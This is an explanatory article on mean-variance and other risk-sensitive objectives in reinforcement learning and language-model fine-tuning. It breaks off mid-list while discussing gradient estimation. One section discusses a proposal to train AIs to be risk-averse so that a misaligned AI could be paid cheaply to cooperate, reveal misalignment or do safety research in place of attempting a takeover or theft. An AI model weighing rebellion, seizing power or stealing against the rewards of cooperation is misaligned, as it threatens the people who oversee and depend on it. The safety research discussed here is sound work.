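# Mean-variance objectives for reinforcement learning agents and the problem of equilibrium in games between risk-averse players

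## Returns, variance and Nash equilibrium

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Most agents learn to maximize their average total reward. A mean-variance objective subtracts from this average a penalty proportional to the variance of the total reward, so the agent gives up some average reward for a more predictable result. Investors have compared portfolios this way since the economist Harry Markowitz's work in the 1950s. The penalty is harder to handle when several agents share an environment and each one's reward depends on what the others do. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and one may not exist when players dislike variance.

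### States, actions and returns

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning introduces the basic vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, using the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot is in some state (its battery is either high or low) and chooses an action, which is to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. The environment, meaning everything the agent cannot change at will, then produces a reward and a new state. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The robot cannot know beforehand which searches will drain the battery, because the model contains only the probability that one will.

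A **policy** is the agent's rule for acting. Formally, it gives every state a probability for each available action. "On a low battery, recharge" is a policy, and so is "on a low battery, recharge nine times in ten and otherwise search". An **episode** is one complete run, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze, after which everything resets. The **return**, written G, is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. Often the later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

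G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours agents that finish sooner (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

The same policy produces different returns in different episodes because the environment is random and the policy may be too. The **expected return**, E[G], is the average return over this randomness. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto propose the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected value of summed reward. A variance penalty departs from that hypothesis because it makes the objective also depend on how widely the sum spreads around its average.

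### Variance and the price of risk

Take a choice between 40 dollars for sure and a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing. The toss has an average of 50. **Variance** is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]

Both outcomes of the toss lie 50 from the mean, so its variance is 50² = 2,500. The sure payment has variance zero. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, give an equivalent formula that they credit to the statistician Corrado Gini. It defines variance as half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Two tosses of this coin pay different amounts half the time, so the formula also gives ½ × ½ × 100² = 2,500. Variance can therefore be read as a measure of how much the returns from two runs of the same policy tend to differ. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome does not change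 it, so a toss between 1,100 and 1,000 dollars has the same variance as the original.

The **mean-variance objective** puts the two quantities into one score:

J = E[G] − λ Var(G)

The weight λ is the **risk-aversion coefficient**. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary expected return. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this objective as a sequential generalisation of Markowitz's portfolio theory and traces its use in sequential decisions to Sobel and White. The variance is that of the whole episode's return, so rewards that vary from step to step but always add up to the same total carry no penalty.

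In the example, the sure payment scores 40 for any λ, and the toss scores 50 − 2,500λ. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.004. The agent chooses the toss below that value (at λ = 0.002 the toss scores 45) and the sure 40 dollars above it (at λ = 0.01 the toss scores 25).

That threshold looks tiny, but its size means nothing until one knows the unit of payment. The mean is in dollars and the variance is in squared dollars, so λ has to be in "per dollar" for the subtraction to make sense. Counting the same money in cents moves the threshold by a factor of a hundred:

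| | In dollars | In cents |
|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 40 | 4,000 |
| Mean of the toss | 50 | 5,000 |
| Variance of the toss | 2,500 | 25,000,000 |
| λ at which the agent is indifferent | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

Multiplying every reward by a factor c multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c². Luo and colleagues list this as a difference between variance and measures such as the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, here 50 dollars), which grow in proportion to the payoffs. Anyone who rescales the rewards by c must therefore divide λ by c to keep the agent's choices the same. With a fixed λ, the agent's choices can change with the size of the stakes. At λ = 0.003 per dollar, the agent prefers the toss, which scores 42.5 against 40. If all the payments double, the toss scores 100 − 0.003 × 10,000 = 70 against a sure 80, so the same agent refuses it.

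### Splitting variance into parts

Risk often arrives in layers: one chance event settles which situation the agent is in, and a second settles what it gets there. The **law of total variance** separates the layers. If X records which case has come up, then

Var(G) = E[Var(G | X)] + Var(E[G | X])

The first term is the average of the variances within each case, and the second is the variance of the case averages.

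Suppose the agent flips its own coin to decide whether to take the 40 dollars or the gamble. The variance is 0 if it takes the 40 dollars and 2,500 if it gambles, for an average of 1,250. The means of the two options are 40 and 50, each 5 away from the overall mean of 45, so the variance between them is 25 and the total variance is 1,275. We can check this directly. The agent ends up with 40 half the time, 100 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, and that distribution also has a variance of 1,275. The extra 25 comes entirely from the agent's own coin and would disappear if the two options had the same mean.

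### Games, strategies and best responses

In the simplest kind of game, all players act once, at the same time, and the episode ends. The return is then the **payoff**. A **payoff matrix** lists the payoffs for each combination of actions. The matrix below is from *Playing cooperatively with possibly treacherous partner* (2013), with names added for the actions. It adds a third action, which gives both players zero, to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

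| | Heads | Tails | Sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sit out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A **pure strategy** is a single action. A **mixed strategy** is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as heads half the time and tails half the time. In a game with only one state, a mixed strategy is the same as a policy that randomises. The players draw their actions independently.

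A **best response** is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible score against the other players' strategies. For now, the score is the expected payoff. If the column player shows heads 70% of the time and tails 30%, the row player expects −0.4 from heads, 0.4 from tails and 0 from sitting out, so her best response is tails. If the column player shows each side half the time, all three actions have an expected payoff of 0, so all are best responses.

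A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. In this game, it is an equilibrium for both players to sit out, since neither can earn anything by playing alone. It is also an equilibrium for both to show heads and tails with equal probability. This second equilibrium is the only one in plain matching pennies, which has no option to sit out, because for every pair of pure strategies one of the players wants to switch. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good result. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Murphy uses, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect and get −3 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

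### Nash's theorem and the role of linearity

Standard matching pennies has an equilibrium only because players may randomise. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in randomised (mixed) strategies.

The theorem rests on one property of expected payoffs. If a player chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise, while everyone else's strategy stays fixed, her expected payoff is

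p × (expected payoff of A) + (1 − p) × (expected payoff of B)

Her expected payoff is therefore linear in her own probabilities, so the expected payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of those of its components and can't exceed the best of them. If A and B are both best responses, so is every mixture of them. Randomising between them doesn't change her expected payoff, but it can prevent her opponents from exploiting her.

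*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gives the first proof in barely a page. The proof assigns to each combination of strategies the set of all combinations that are best responses to it. Because of linearity, this set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of best responses, which makes it an equilibrium.

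*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives a second, more concrete proof. It defines a procedure that adjusts any combination of mixed strategies. For each player, a pure strategy's gain is how much better it would do than her current mixture, or zero if it would do no better. The procedure adds these gains to the matching probabilities and rescales each player's probabilities to sum to one. It is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. In that combination, each player's mixture includes at least one pure strategy that does no better than the mixture itself, because a mixture's payoff is the weighted average of its pure strategies' payoffs. That strategy has zero gain, so rescaling would shrink its probability if any of her other gains were positive. Its probability doesn't change, so all her gains are zero.

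Both arguments require the value of a mixture to equal the average of the values of its parts. Nash's theorem can fail for players whose objectives penalize variance, because the variance of a mixture also includes a between-cases term.

### Strategic and environmental randomness

The two equilibria of the extended pennies game have the same expected payoff, zero, but different risk. When both players sit out, the payoff is always zero. When both show heads and tails with equal probability, each wins or loses 1 on every play, so the variance is 1. All of this variance is **strategic randomness**, meaning it comes from the players' mixed strategies and disappears once both actions are known.

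**Environmental randomness** is the uncertainty that remains when every player's action is fixed. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) contains a small game that has both kinds:

| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 + ξ, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **x₂** | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

Here ξ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the players choose x₁ and y₁, player 1 gets 2 or 0, and she can't predict which even if she knows both strategies. ξ affects only this one of the four cells, whereas in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (2020) the payoff from each combination of pure strategies is a random variable. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the term "exogenous uncertainty" for uncertainty that does not depend on the players' decisions. The draw of ξ fits that description, although the players' choices determine whether it affects the payoff.

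The law of total variance separates the two kinds if each combination of actions is treated as a "case". Suppose both players in this game choose each action half the time, so that every cell has probability ¼. Player 1's payoff varies only within the first cell, where its variance is 1, so the environmental part is ¼ × 1 = 0.25. Her average payoffs in the four cells are 1, 0, 2 and −1, and the variance of these averages, 1.25, is the strategic part. The total variance of her payoff is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5.

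A learning agent does not automatically distinguish strategic from environmental variance. Murphy notes that an agent can treat the other players as part of its environment and apply single-agent methods, in which case its payoffs vary for both reasons at once. The strategic variance changes whenever another player revises her strategy, and it falls to zero if everyone settles on a pure strategy. The environmental variance can remain even then. If these two players settle on x₁ and y₁, player 1 still faces a variance of 1.

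## Why agents are trained on mean minus variance, and what the penalty gets wrong

An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between 50 dollars for sure and a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing. Many people who train agents would not be indifferent, either because they want to avoid bad results or because they want predictable ones. A variance penalty is better at making results predictable than at preventing bad ones, because it penalises a return above the mean as heavily as one equally far below it.

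### Reasons to care about spread

The expected return is a good guide to what an agent will earn over many episodes. Over 10,000 tosses of the coin, the variance of the average payment is 2,500 / 10,000 = 0.25, so the average will almost certainly be within 2 dollars of 50. Someone who tosses once gets 0 or 100. The spread of a single return matters more when episodes are few or take a lot of resources to run.

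This argument works for the average payment but not for the total. The total from n independent tosses has n times the mean and n times the variance of a single toss. An agent that scores the total with a fixed λ therefore ranks n tosses against n sure payments as it ranks one toss against one sure payment. If it prefers 40 dollars to a single toss, it also prefers 400,000 dollars to the total from 10,000 tosses, which would almost certainly be about 500,000 dollars. Anyone who penalises variance because episodes are few should reduce λ in proportion to 1/n as the number of episodes n grows.

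Some failures also do more harm than later successes can make up for. Luo and colleagues mention collisions in autonomous driving and huge losses in portfolio management. Surprisingly good results are not a problem in either field, so the worry is only about the lower end of the distribution.

In other settings, a surprise in either direction is unwelcome. If a production line makes 900 parts one day and 1,100 the next, the next stage has to wait for parts on the first day and store the surplus on the second. A steady 1,000 a day is worth more than the same average with swings, so manufacturing is one of the test cases for variance-penalised agents.

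Noise in the reward signal is another reason to train agents to be cautious. Training favours whatever scores highest, and when the scores contain errors, the highest score is often one that an error has inflated. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates this with three options, the worst of which has the least reliable score. In 1,000 simulated sets of noisy scores, a policy that used only the scores did worse than choosing uniformly at random in 39% of cases, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also used the variance of each score.

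### Three kinds of spread in language-model training

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect human judgements of the model's responses, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and train the language model to earn high predicted rewards. Several research groups have made this process risk-averse, but they measure spread over different things, and only some subtract a variance.

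Banerjee and colleagues study uncertainty in the reward model. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave clearly different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Ordinary training penalizes the language model for moving away from its original probabilities. Their method multiplies this penalty by the variance of the reward estimate, rather than subtracting the variance from the reward. The language model therefore stays close to its original behaviour where the estimate is unreliable and can change more where the estimate is reliable.

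The experiments covered seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards. For each pairing, 80 policies were trained with the variance weighting and 80 without it. The average final reward hardly differed between the two groups, but the weighting reduced the variance of the reward across policies by a factor of 2.5 to 9. For GPT-2, the share of policies that ended up worse than the original model fell from 29% to 5%. The smallest relative improvement in this share was from 48% to 41%, for Mistral-7B with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge.

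In six of the pairings, the judge was a language model that gave an interval of plausible scores between 1 and 100, and the researchers treated the midpoint of that interval as the true reward. These experiments therefore test whether the method protects against noise around the judge's opinion, not whether it protects against a judge that is wrong. Ordinary training gave the penalty a weight of 1, but the variance of a score drawn uniformly from an interval exceeds 1 whenever the interval is wider than about 3.5 points, so some of the extra stability may come from holding the model closer to its starting point.

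Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, measure disagreement between objectives within a single response. A medical answer might score well for clarity and badly for completeness, and an average over the criteria lets one make up for the other. RVPO (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization) first standardises each criterion's score across several responses to the same prompt, giving values Z. It then combines them with a soft minimum:

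score = −(1/k) ln(average of e^(−kZ) over the criteria)

When k or the disagreement is small, this is close to the mean of the Z values minus k/2 times their variance. As k grows, it approaches the lowest Z, so the weakest criterion determines the result.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on medical prompts with 5 to 17 criteria each and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 questions. With the 14-billion-parameter model, RVPO's best checkpoint averaged 0.254 over five training runs, compared with 0.207 for GDPO, an otherwise similar method that averages the criteria. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 0.217 and 0.042, and the gap had widened. A simpler baseline, in which the judge gave one overall grade, reached 0.242 at its best checkpoint. RVPO's lead over that baseline is smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs (0.017).

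The spread across the different responses a model might give to the same prompt is the closest match to the return variance in the mean-variance objective. Research on this spread, however, uses **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 20% of responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) optimises CVaR for a fixed fraction and reports a higher average reward on the least favourable prompts than the other methods tested.

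Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. On a task that rewards harmless responses, the adjustable model averaged 8.54 over its worst 20% of responses, although it had not been trained at that setting. A model trained specifically for the worst 20% averaged 8.58, and the untrained model averaged −2.83.

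Their comparisons between fixed-risk models also show no clear drawback to caution. On the harmlessness task, a model trained on its worst 10% of responses beat one trained on its worst 90%, both over the worst 20% (8.48 against 5.57) and over the worst 80% (9.14 against 8.74). On a task that rewards positive film reviews, the cautious model did better over the worst 20% (0.66 against 0.29) but worse over the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89). The review scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 across five runs, so that 0.10 shortfall is well within the noise.

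### Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives a different reason for risk aversion. Developers could pay a misaligned AI, one with goals they did not intend, to cooperate rather than try to seize power. If the AI is risk-neutral in resources and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, they would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources. An AI that values each extra dollar less than the one before would accept a much smaller payment.

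The proposal recommends training AIs to approximate a particular utility function over wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent accepts the same gambles however rich it is. Utility starts at 0 for zero wealth and never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, utility reaches 0.63 at 100 dollars and 0.99 at 500 dollars, after which any further wealth can add less than 0.01.

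Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one gives it practically unlimited resources. At a 50% chance of success, the expected utility of rebelling is just under 0.5. Suppose also that the AI expects its developers to keep a promise to pay x dollars with a probability of only 51%. It then prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be below 1/51, so x must exceed 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18 dollars. Forethought puts the necessary offer at about 394 dollars. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth as much as a permanent wage of roughly 10 cents a day.

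The offer needed depends strongly on how much the AI trusts that it will be paid. If it puts a 99% probability on payment, about 70 dollars is enough. If it thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as payment, no offer is enough, because utility cannot exceed 1. The proposal therefore does not cover AIs that are nearly certain of winning. Forethought argues that less powerful AIs will come first, and that their developers could pay them to reveal misalignment or do safety research.

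An AI that is too risk-averse would choose a small, nearly certain gain from stealing over a larger but less certain reward for cooperating. Suppose it can steal 10 dollars with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of 394 dollars. It cooperates at α = 0.01, but above about α = 0.072 it prefers to steal. α could be much lower than 0.01. At α = 0.000001, the necessary offer rises to about 3.94 million dollars, which could still be affordable for a very capable AI.

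If an agent with exponential utility rejects a gamble once, it also rejects any number of independent repetitions, so it is not swayed by the argument that risks average out. The same is true of a mean-variance agent with a fixed λ. This is a drawback for someone who wants good results over many episodes. Forethought counts it as an advantage, because an AI could not reason its way back to risk neutrality by considering how many similar choices it or its copies will face.

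The main uncertainty is whether risk aversion learned from small gambles would persist when an agent has a real opportunity to take over. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) provides some early evidence. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with α = 0.01 and trained four Qwen and Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if such a description were always in their instructions. The training prompts were open-ended situations without the benchmark's menus of numerical probabilities.

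On test questions in a changed format, the best character-trained Qwen models chose the option that fits α = 0.01 in 90% and 95% of cases. Models trained directly on the benchmark's format did so in 46% to 57%. For the Gemma models, training on the format worked at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested its exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards. These were hypothetical choices by fairly small models, so they don't settle the question about takeover.

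### From exponential utility to mean minus variance

Forethought's AI has a concave utility function, so it values each extra dollar less than the last, whereas a mean-variance agent subtracts a penalty for variance. The two approaches agree exactly in one case.

The **certainty equivalent** of a gamble X is the sure amount that the agent values equally. For exponential utility it is

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)]

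Researchers also call this quantity the **entropic risk** measure. Suppose X has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². To find the expectation, multiply e^(−αx) by the normal density and complete the square in the exponent:

−αx − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(x − μ + ασ²)²/(2σ²) − αμ + α²σ²/2

The squared term on the right belongs to another normal density, with mean μ − ασ², which integrates to 1. What remains is

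E[e^(−αX)] = e^(−αμ + α²σ²/2)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by −α gives

CE(X) = μ − (α/2)σ²

This is the mean-variance objective with λ = α/2, so when returns are normally distributed, an agent that penalises variance makes the same choices as one with exponential utility.

The coin toss is far from normally distributed, but the formula is still close to exact. With α = 0.01, it gives 50 − 0.005 × 2,500 = 37.5 dollars. The exact certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.5 + 0.5e^(−1)) = 37.99 dollars, which Dhoot and colleagues round to 38. Both figures are below 40, so the agent takes the sure 40 dollars either way.

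The approximation fails when the stakes are large compared with 1/α. If the toss pays 1,000 dollars or nothing, its mean is 500 and its variance 250,000, so the formula gives 500 − 1,250 = −750. The exact value is 69.31 dollars. A mean-variance agent with λ = 0.005 would pay up to 750 dollars to avoid a free chance to win 1,000, whereas an agent with exponential utility would accept it.

Raising the prize further hardly changes the exact value, which stays just below 100 × ln 2, or 69.31 dollars. Forethought's AI would value a 50% chance at the whole universe at the same amount. The variance penalty, however, grows with the square of the prize. A mean-variance AI would therefore turn down such a takeover even if nobody offered it anything to refrain, but it would also turn down a harmless windfall of the same size and probability.

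### When spread is useful

The sign of α can also be reversed, which makes the agent seek risk. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, do this to help models find new solutions to mathematical problems. Their objective for each prompt is

(1/β) ln E[e^(βr)]

Here r is the reward of a sampled answer and β is positive. For small β this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, and for large β it approaches the highest reward.

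A pretrained language model already favours certain kinds of solution, and ordinary training can strengthen these without finding better ones. The researchers reproduced this problem with 100 actions, starting the agent near an action worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1. The risk-neutral agent stayed at 0.6, while agents with β of 4 or more reached 1. Beyond some point, larger values of β slowed learning.

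On six mathematics benchmarks, the chance that a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct was 26.6% with ordinary training and 28.6% with risk-seeking training. The chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct rose from 45.3% to 48.3%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, single-answer accuracy barely changed (21.4% to 21.3%), but the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 rose from 37.5% to 42.0%. The larger model solved some problems it had always failed before and made occasional mistakes on some it had always solved.

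Variation between answers helps here because failed attempts do little harm and one success is enough. An agent that drives a car or manages an investment fund cannot discard a bad outcome and keep a better one. Whether an agent should avoid or seek variance therefore depends on whether it can discard its failures.

### Punishing good surprises

Variance treats gains and losses symmetrically. A 10% chance of winning 100 dollars has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, and so does a gamble that pays 20 dollars nine times in ten and loses 80 otherwise. At λ = 0.005, both score 5.5. An agent with exponential utility and α = 0.01 values the first at 6.53 dollars and the second at only 4.14, because it dislikes a rare large loss more than it dislikes missing a rare large gain.

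A more serious fault is that the variance penalty can make an agent choose an option that is clearly worse than another. Let λ = 1.5, and let the agent choose between a sure payment of 1 and an even chance of 1 or 3. The gamble **dominates** the sure payment, because it never pays less and pays more half the time. But the gamble has mean 2 and variance 1, so it scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the agent takes the sure payment, which scores 1. The same fault can lead players in a game to choose dominated actions.

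The reason becomes clear if one outcome x, with probability p, rises by a small amount ε. The mean rises by pε and the variance changes by 2p(x − μ)ε, where μ is the mean. The score therefore changes by

pε × (1 − 2λ(x − μ))

This is negative whenever x lies more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, so improving an outcome beyond that point lowers the score. The problem occurs for every positive λ if outcomes can be large enough. For example, an agent rejects a 50% chance of a free bonus whenever the bonus exceeds 2/λ.

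The same calculation applies to a variant of RVPO that Montero and colleagues tested, which subtracts the variance between criteria directly, with a weight of 1. Once a criterion is more than half a unit above the response's average, improving it further lowers the response's score. The soft minimum, by contrast, rises whenever any criterion improves. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the direct penalty scored 0.222 at its best checkpoint, against 0.254 for the soft minimum. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it had fallen to 0.023 by the end of training, against 0.154. The two scored about the same at 7 billion parameters, the size on which the researchers had chosen the weights, so the direct penalty may need more careful tuning rather than being worse at every size.

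### Other measures of risk

Several alternatives treat good surprises more sensibly. Semivariance is the average of (X − μ)², with the square set to zero for outcomes above the mean. Gini deviation is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws, ½E|X − X′|. Gini's formula for variance is the same except that it squares the difference. CVaR and entropic risk are complete objectives, so the agent maximises them instead of subtracting them from the mean.

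The table applies each measure to the same choice. The weight on the three penalties is 1.5, and the entropic measure uses α = 3, which corresponds to λ = 1.5.

| Score | Sure 1 | Even chance of 1 or 3 | When a dominated option can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 1.5 × variance | 1 | 0.5 | At any positive weight, if gains are large enough |
| Mean − 1.5 × semivariance | 1 | 1.25 | At any positive weight, if gains are large enough |
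| Mean − 1.5 × Gini deviation | 1 | 1.25 | Only at weights above 1 |
| CVaR, worst half | 1 | 1 | Never, but it can tie |
| Entropic risk, α = 3 | 1 | 1.23 | Never |

Semivariance passes this test but still has the same fault. A larger gain raises the mean, so the unchanged low outcome falls further below it. If the gamble pays 1 or 4, its mean is 2.5 and its semivariance is 1.125. Its score is then about 0.81, so the agent goes back to choosing the sure 1.

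When the penalty is Gini deviation with a weight of at most 1, better outcomes can't lower an agent's score. The average of two draws minus half the distance between them is the lower of the two, so the mean minus the Gini deviation equals the expected value of the lower of two independent draws. At any weight between 0 and 1, the score is a weighted average of this value and the ordinary mean, and better outcomes can't reduce either of them. Above 1, the ordinary mean gets a negative weight, so better outcomes can lower the score. At a weight of 1.5, an agent would reject a one-in-four chance of raising its payment from 1 to 3, because the gamble scores 0.94 and a certain payment of 1 scores 1.

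An agent that maximizes CVaR never prefers a dominated option, but it ignores every outcome outside the chosen fraction. If that fraction is the worst half, the possible payment of 3 doesn't affect the score, and neither would a payment of 3 million. Subtracting the *CVaR deviation* (the mean minus the CVaR) from the mean takes the rest of the distribution into account. This variant also reliably avoids dominated options only up to a weight of 1. At a weight of 1.5, the gamble scores 0.5, the same as under the variance penalty.

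Entropic risk depends on every outcome, and a better outcome always improves it, because exponential utility rises with wealth. But it is sensitive to rare disasters. At α = 0.01, a loss of 1,000 dollars contributes about 22,000 (e^10) times as much to the expectation as an outcome of zero, so a few extreme episodes can determine the estimate.

### The case for keeping variance

Luo and colleagues attribute the wide use of variance in portfolio management to its simplicity and ease of interpretation. The mean-variance objective has a single parameter, λ, which is the amount of average return the agent will give up to reduce variance by one unit. Computing the objective requires only the average return and the average squared return, so a designer does not have to model the whole distribution or decide which fraction of cases counts as the tail. Variance estimates also use every episode, while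 an estimate of CVaR at the worst 5% depends on only about 50 of every 1,000 once the cutoff is known.

Variance penalties are simple, but they can make training difficult. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, they made policy updates unstable, whereas Gini deviation and CVaR deviation performed consistently.

The dominance fault also matters less in some applications. On a production line, where both too much and too little output are problems, a penalty on high outcomes may be what the designer wants, although the reward arguably should have included the cost of surplus already. Where higher returns are better, the designer can choose λ to suit their range. If all possible returns lie within an interval of length R, no outcome can be more than R above the mean, and the agent never prefers a dominated option as long as λ is at most 1/(2R). For returns between 0 and 100 dollars, the limit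 is 0.005 per dollar. That still allows the agent to prefer 40 dollars to the coin toss, which requires a λ of only 0.004.

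## Estimating variance from repeated play

A learning agent usually doesn't know the odds of a game, so it has to estimate the variance from the payoffs it has received so far. Suppose it plays a fair coin toss five times, for 100 dollars or nothing each time, and gets 100, 0, 100, 0 and 0. The average is 40. Each win is 60 above the average and each loss is 40 below it, so the squared differences add up to 2 × 3,600 + 3 × 1,600 = 12,000. Dividing by five gives an estimated variance of 2,400 and dividing by four gives 3,000, while the true variance is 2,500.

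### The sample variance and its error

The usual **sample variance** divides by one less than the number of payoffs:

s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / (n − 1)

The true mean μ is unknown, so the agent has to measure distances from the sample mean x̄, which makes the sum of squares too small. In the example, the squared distances from the true mean of 50 add up to 12,500, which is 500 more than the sum around the sample mean. This gap is always n(x̄ − μ)², and its average over many samples is the variance σ². The sum around the sample mean therefore averages (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n − 1 corrects for the gap.

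The correction works on average, though not in every sample. In the sample above, the uncorrected estimate was closer to the true variance. Five tosses give a corrected estimate of 0 if all five agree, 2,000 if one differs from the rest, and 3,000 if they split three to two. These values, weighted by their probabilities, average 2,500, whereas the uncorrected estimates average 2,000.

An agent doesn't need to store its payoffs to compute s². It can keep a running mean m and a running sum of squares S, and update both when a new payoff x arrives:

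m_new = m + (x − m)/n

S_new = S + (x − m)(x − m_new)

After four tosses in the example, m is 50 and S is 10,000. The fifth payoff, 0, moves m to 40 and adds (−50) × (−40) = 2,000 to S, which gives 12,000 again.

The standard error of s² is the typical distance between the estimate and the true variance. For five tosses it is 791, nearly a third of the variance. If payoffs have a normal distribution, it is σ²√(2/(n − 1)), so the agent needs 201 payoffs to bring it down to 10% of the variance. For other distributions and large n, it is approximately

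σ² √((κ − 1)/n)

where κ, the kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and much larger when most of the variance comes from rare, extreme outcomes.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

Suppose an option pays 10 dollars a play, but with a probability of 0.001 it also costs the agent 1,000. Its mean is 9 and its variance is 999. The chance that 1,000 plays contain no loss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case all the payoffs are the same and the sample variance is zero. There is another 37% chance of exactly one loss, which gives an almost exactly correct estimate of 1,000. With two or more losses, the estimate is about double the true value or higher.

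With λ = 0.004, the option's true score is about 5, so the agent should prefer a sure 7 dollars. But an agent that has seen no loss scores the option at 10 and chooses it. The option's kurtosis is about 998, so after 1,000 plays the standard error of the variance estimate is about as large as the variance itself. Reducing that error to 10% of the variance takes about 100,000 plays.

Other risk measures have the same problem. The option's CVaR over the worst 5% of plays is −10 dollars, but the estimate from a record without a loss is +10. In *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026) criticise CVaR for averaging rare disasters with ordinary outcomes. They instead use cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice that gives extra weight to unlikely extremes. One of their weighting functions treats a loss with probability 0.001 as if its probability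 were about 0.03. This makes an agent more careful about disasters it knows are possible. But when the agent has to learn the distribution, their guarantee assumes a minimum probability density for every outcome in the range, and the bound gets worse in proportion as that minimum falls.

### The double-sampling problem

Many agents learn by adjusting a policy in whatever direction raises its score, which means estimating the score's derivative, or gradient, from play. Variance makes this harder because it contains the square of an expectation:

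Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])²

Let the agent gamble on the toss with probability p and otherwise take 40 dollars. The derivative of the variance with respect to p is

dVar/dp = dE[G²]/dp − 2 × E[G] × dE[G]/dp

The expected squared payoff is 5,000 for the gamble and 1,600 for the sure payment, so its derivative with respect to p is 5,000 − 1,600 = 3,400. At p = ½, the expected payoff is 45 and its derivative is 50 − 40 = 10. The derivative of the variance is therefore 3,400 − 2 × 45 × 10 = 2,500, so gambling more often raises the variance.

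To estimate the derivative of an expectation from one play, the agent multiplies the payoff by a weight w, the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the action it took. At p = ½, w is +2 for gambling and −2 for the sure payment. Gw averages 10 and G²w averages 3,400, which are the correct derivatives of the mean payoff and the mean squared payoff. The derivative of the variance also requires the product 45 × 10, the mean payoff times its derivative. If the agent estimates this product by multiplying G by Gw from the same play, it gets G²w, which averages 3,400 instead of 450. Its estimate of the whole derivative then averages 3,400 − 6,800 = −3,400, incorrectly indicating that gambling more often reduces the variance.

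*Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) compares this to estimating a variance from a single observation, which is also impossible. The bias shrinks when the agent averages over a batch of plays. If it uses the same n plays for both factors, the estimate has an expected value of 2,500 − 5,900/n, or 2,441 when n = 100.

There are three common ways to remove or reduce the bias:

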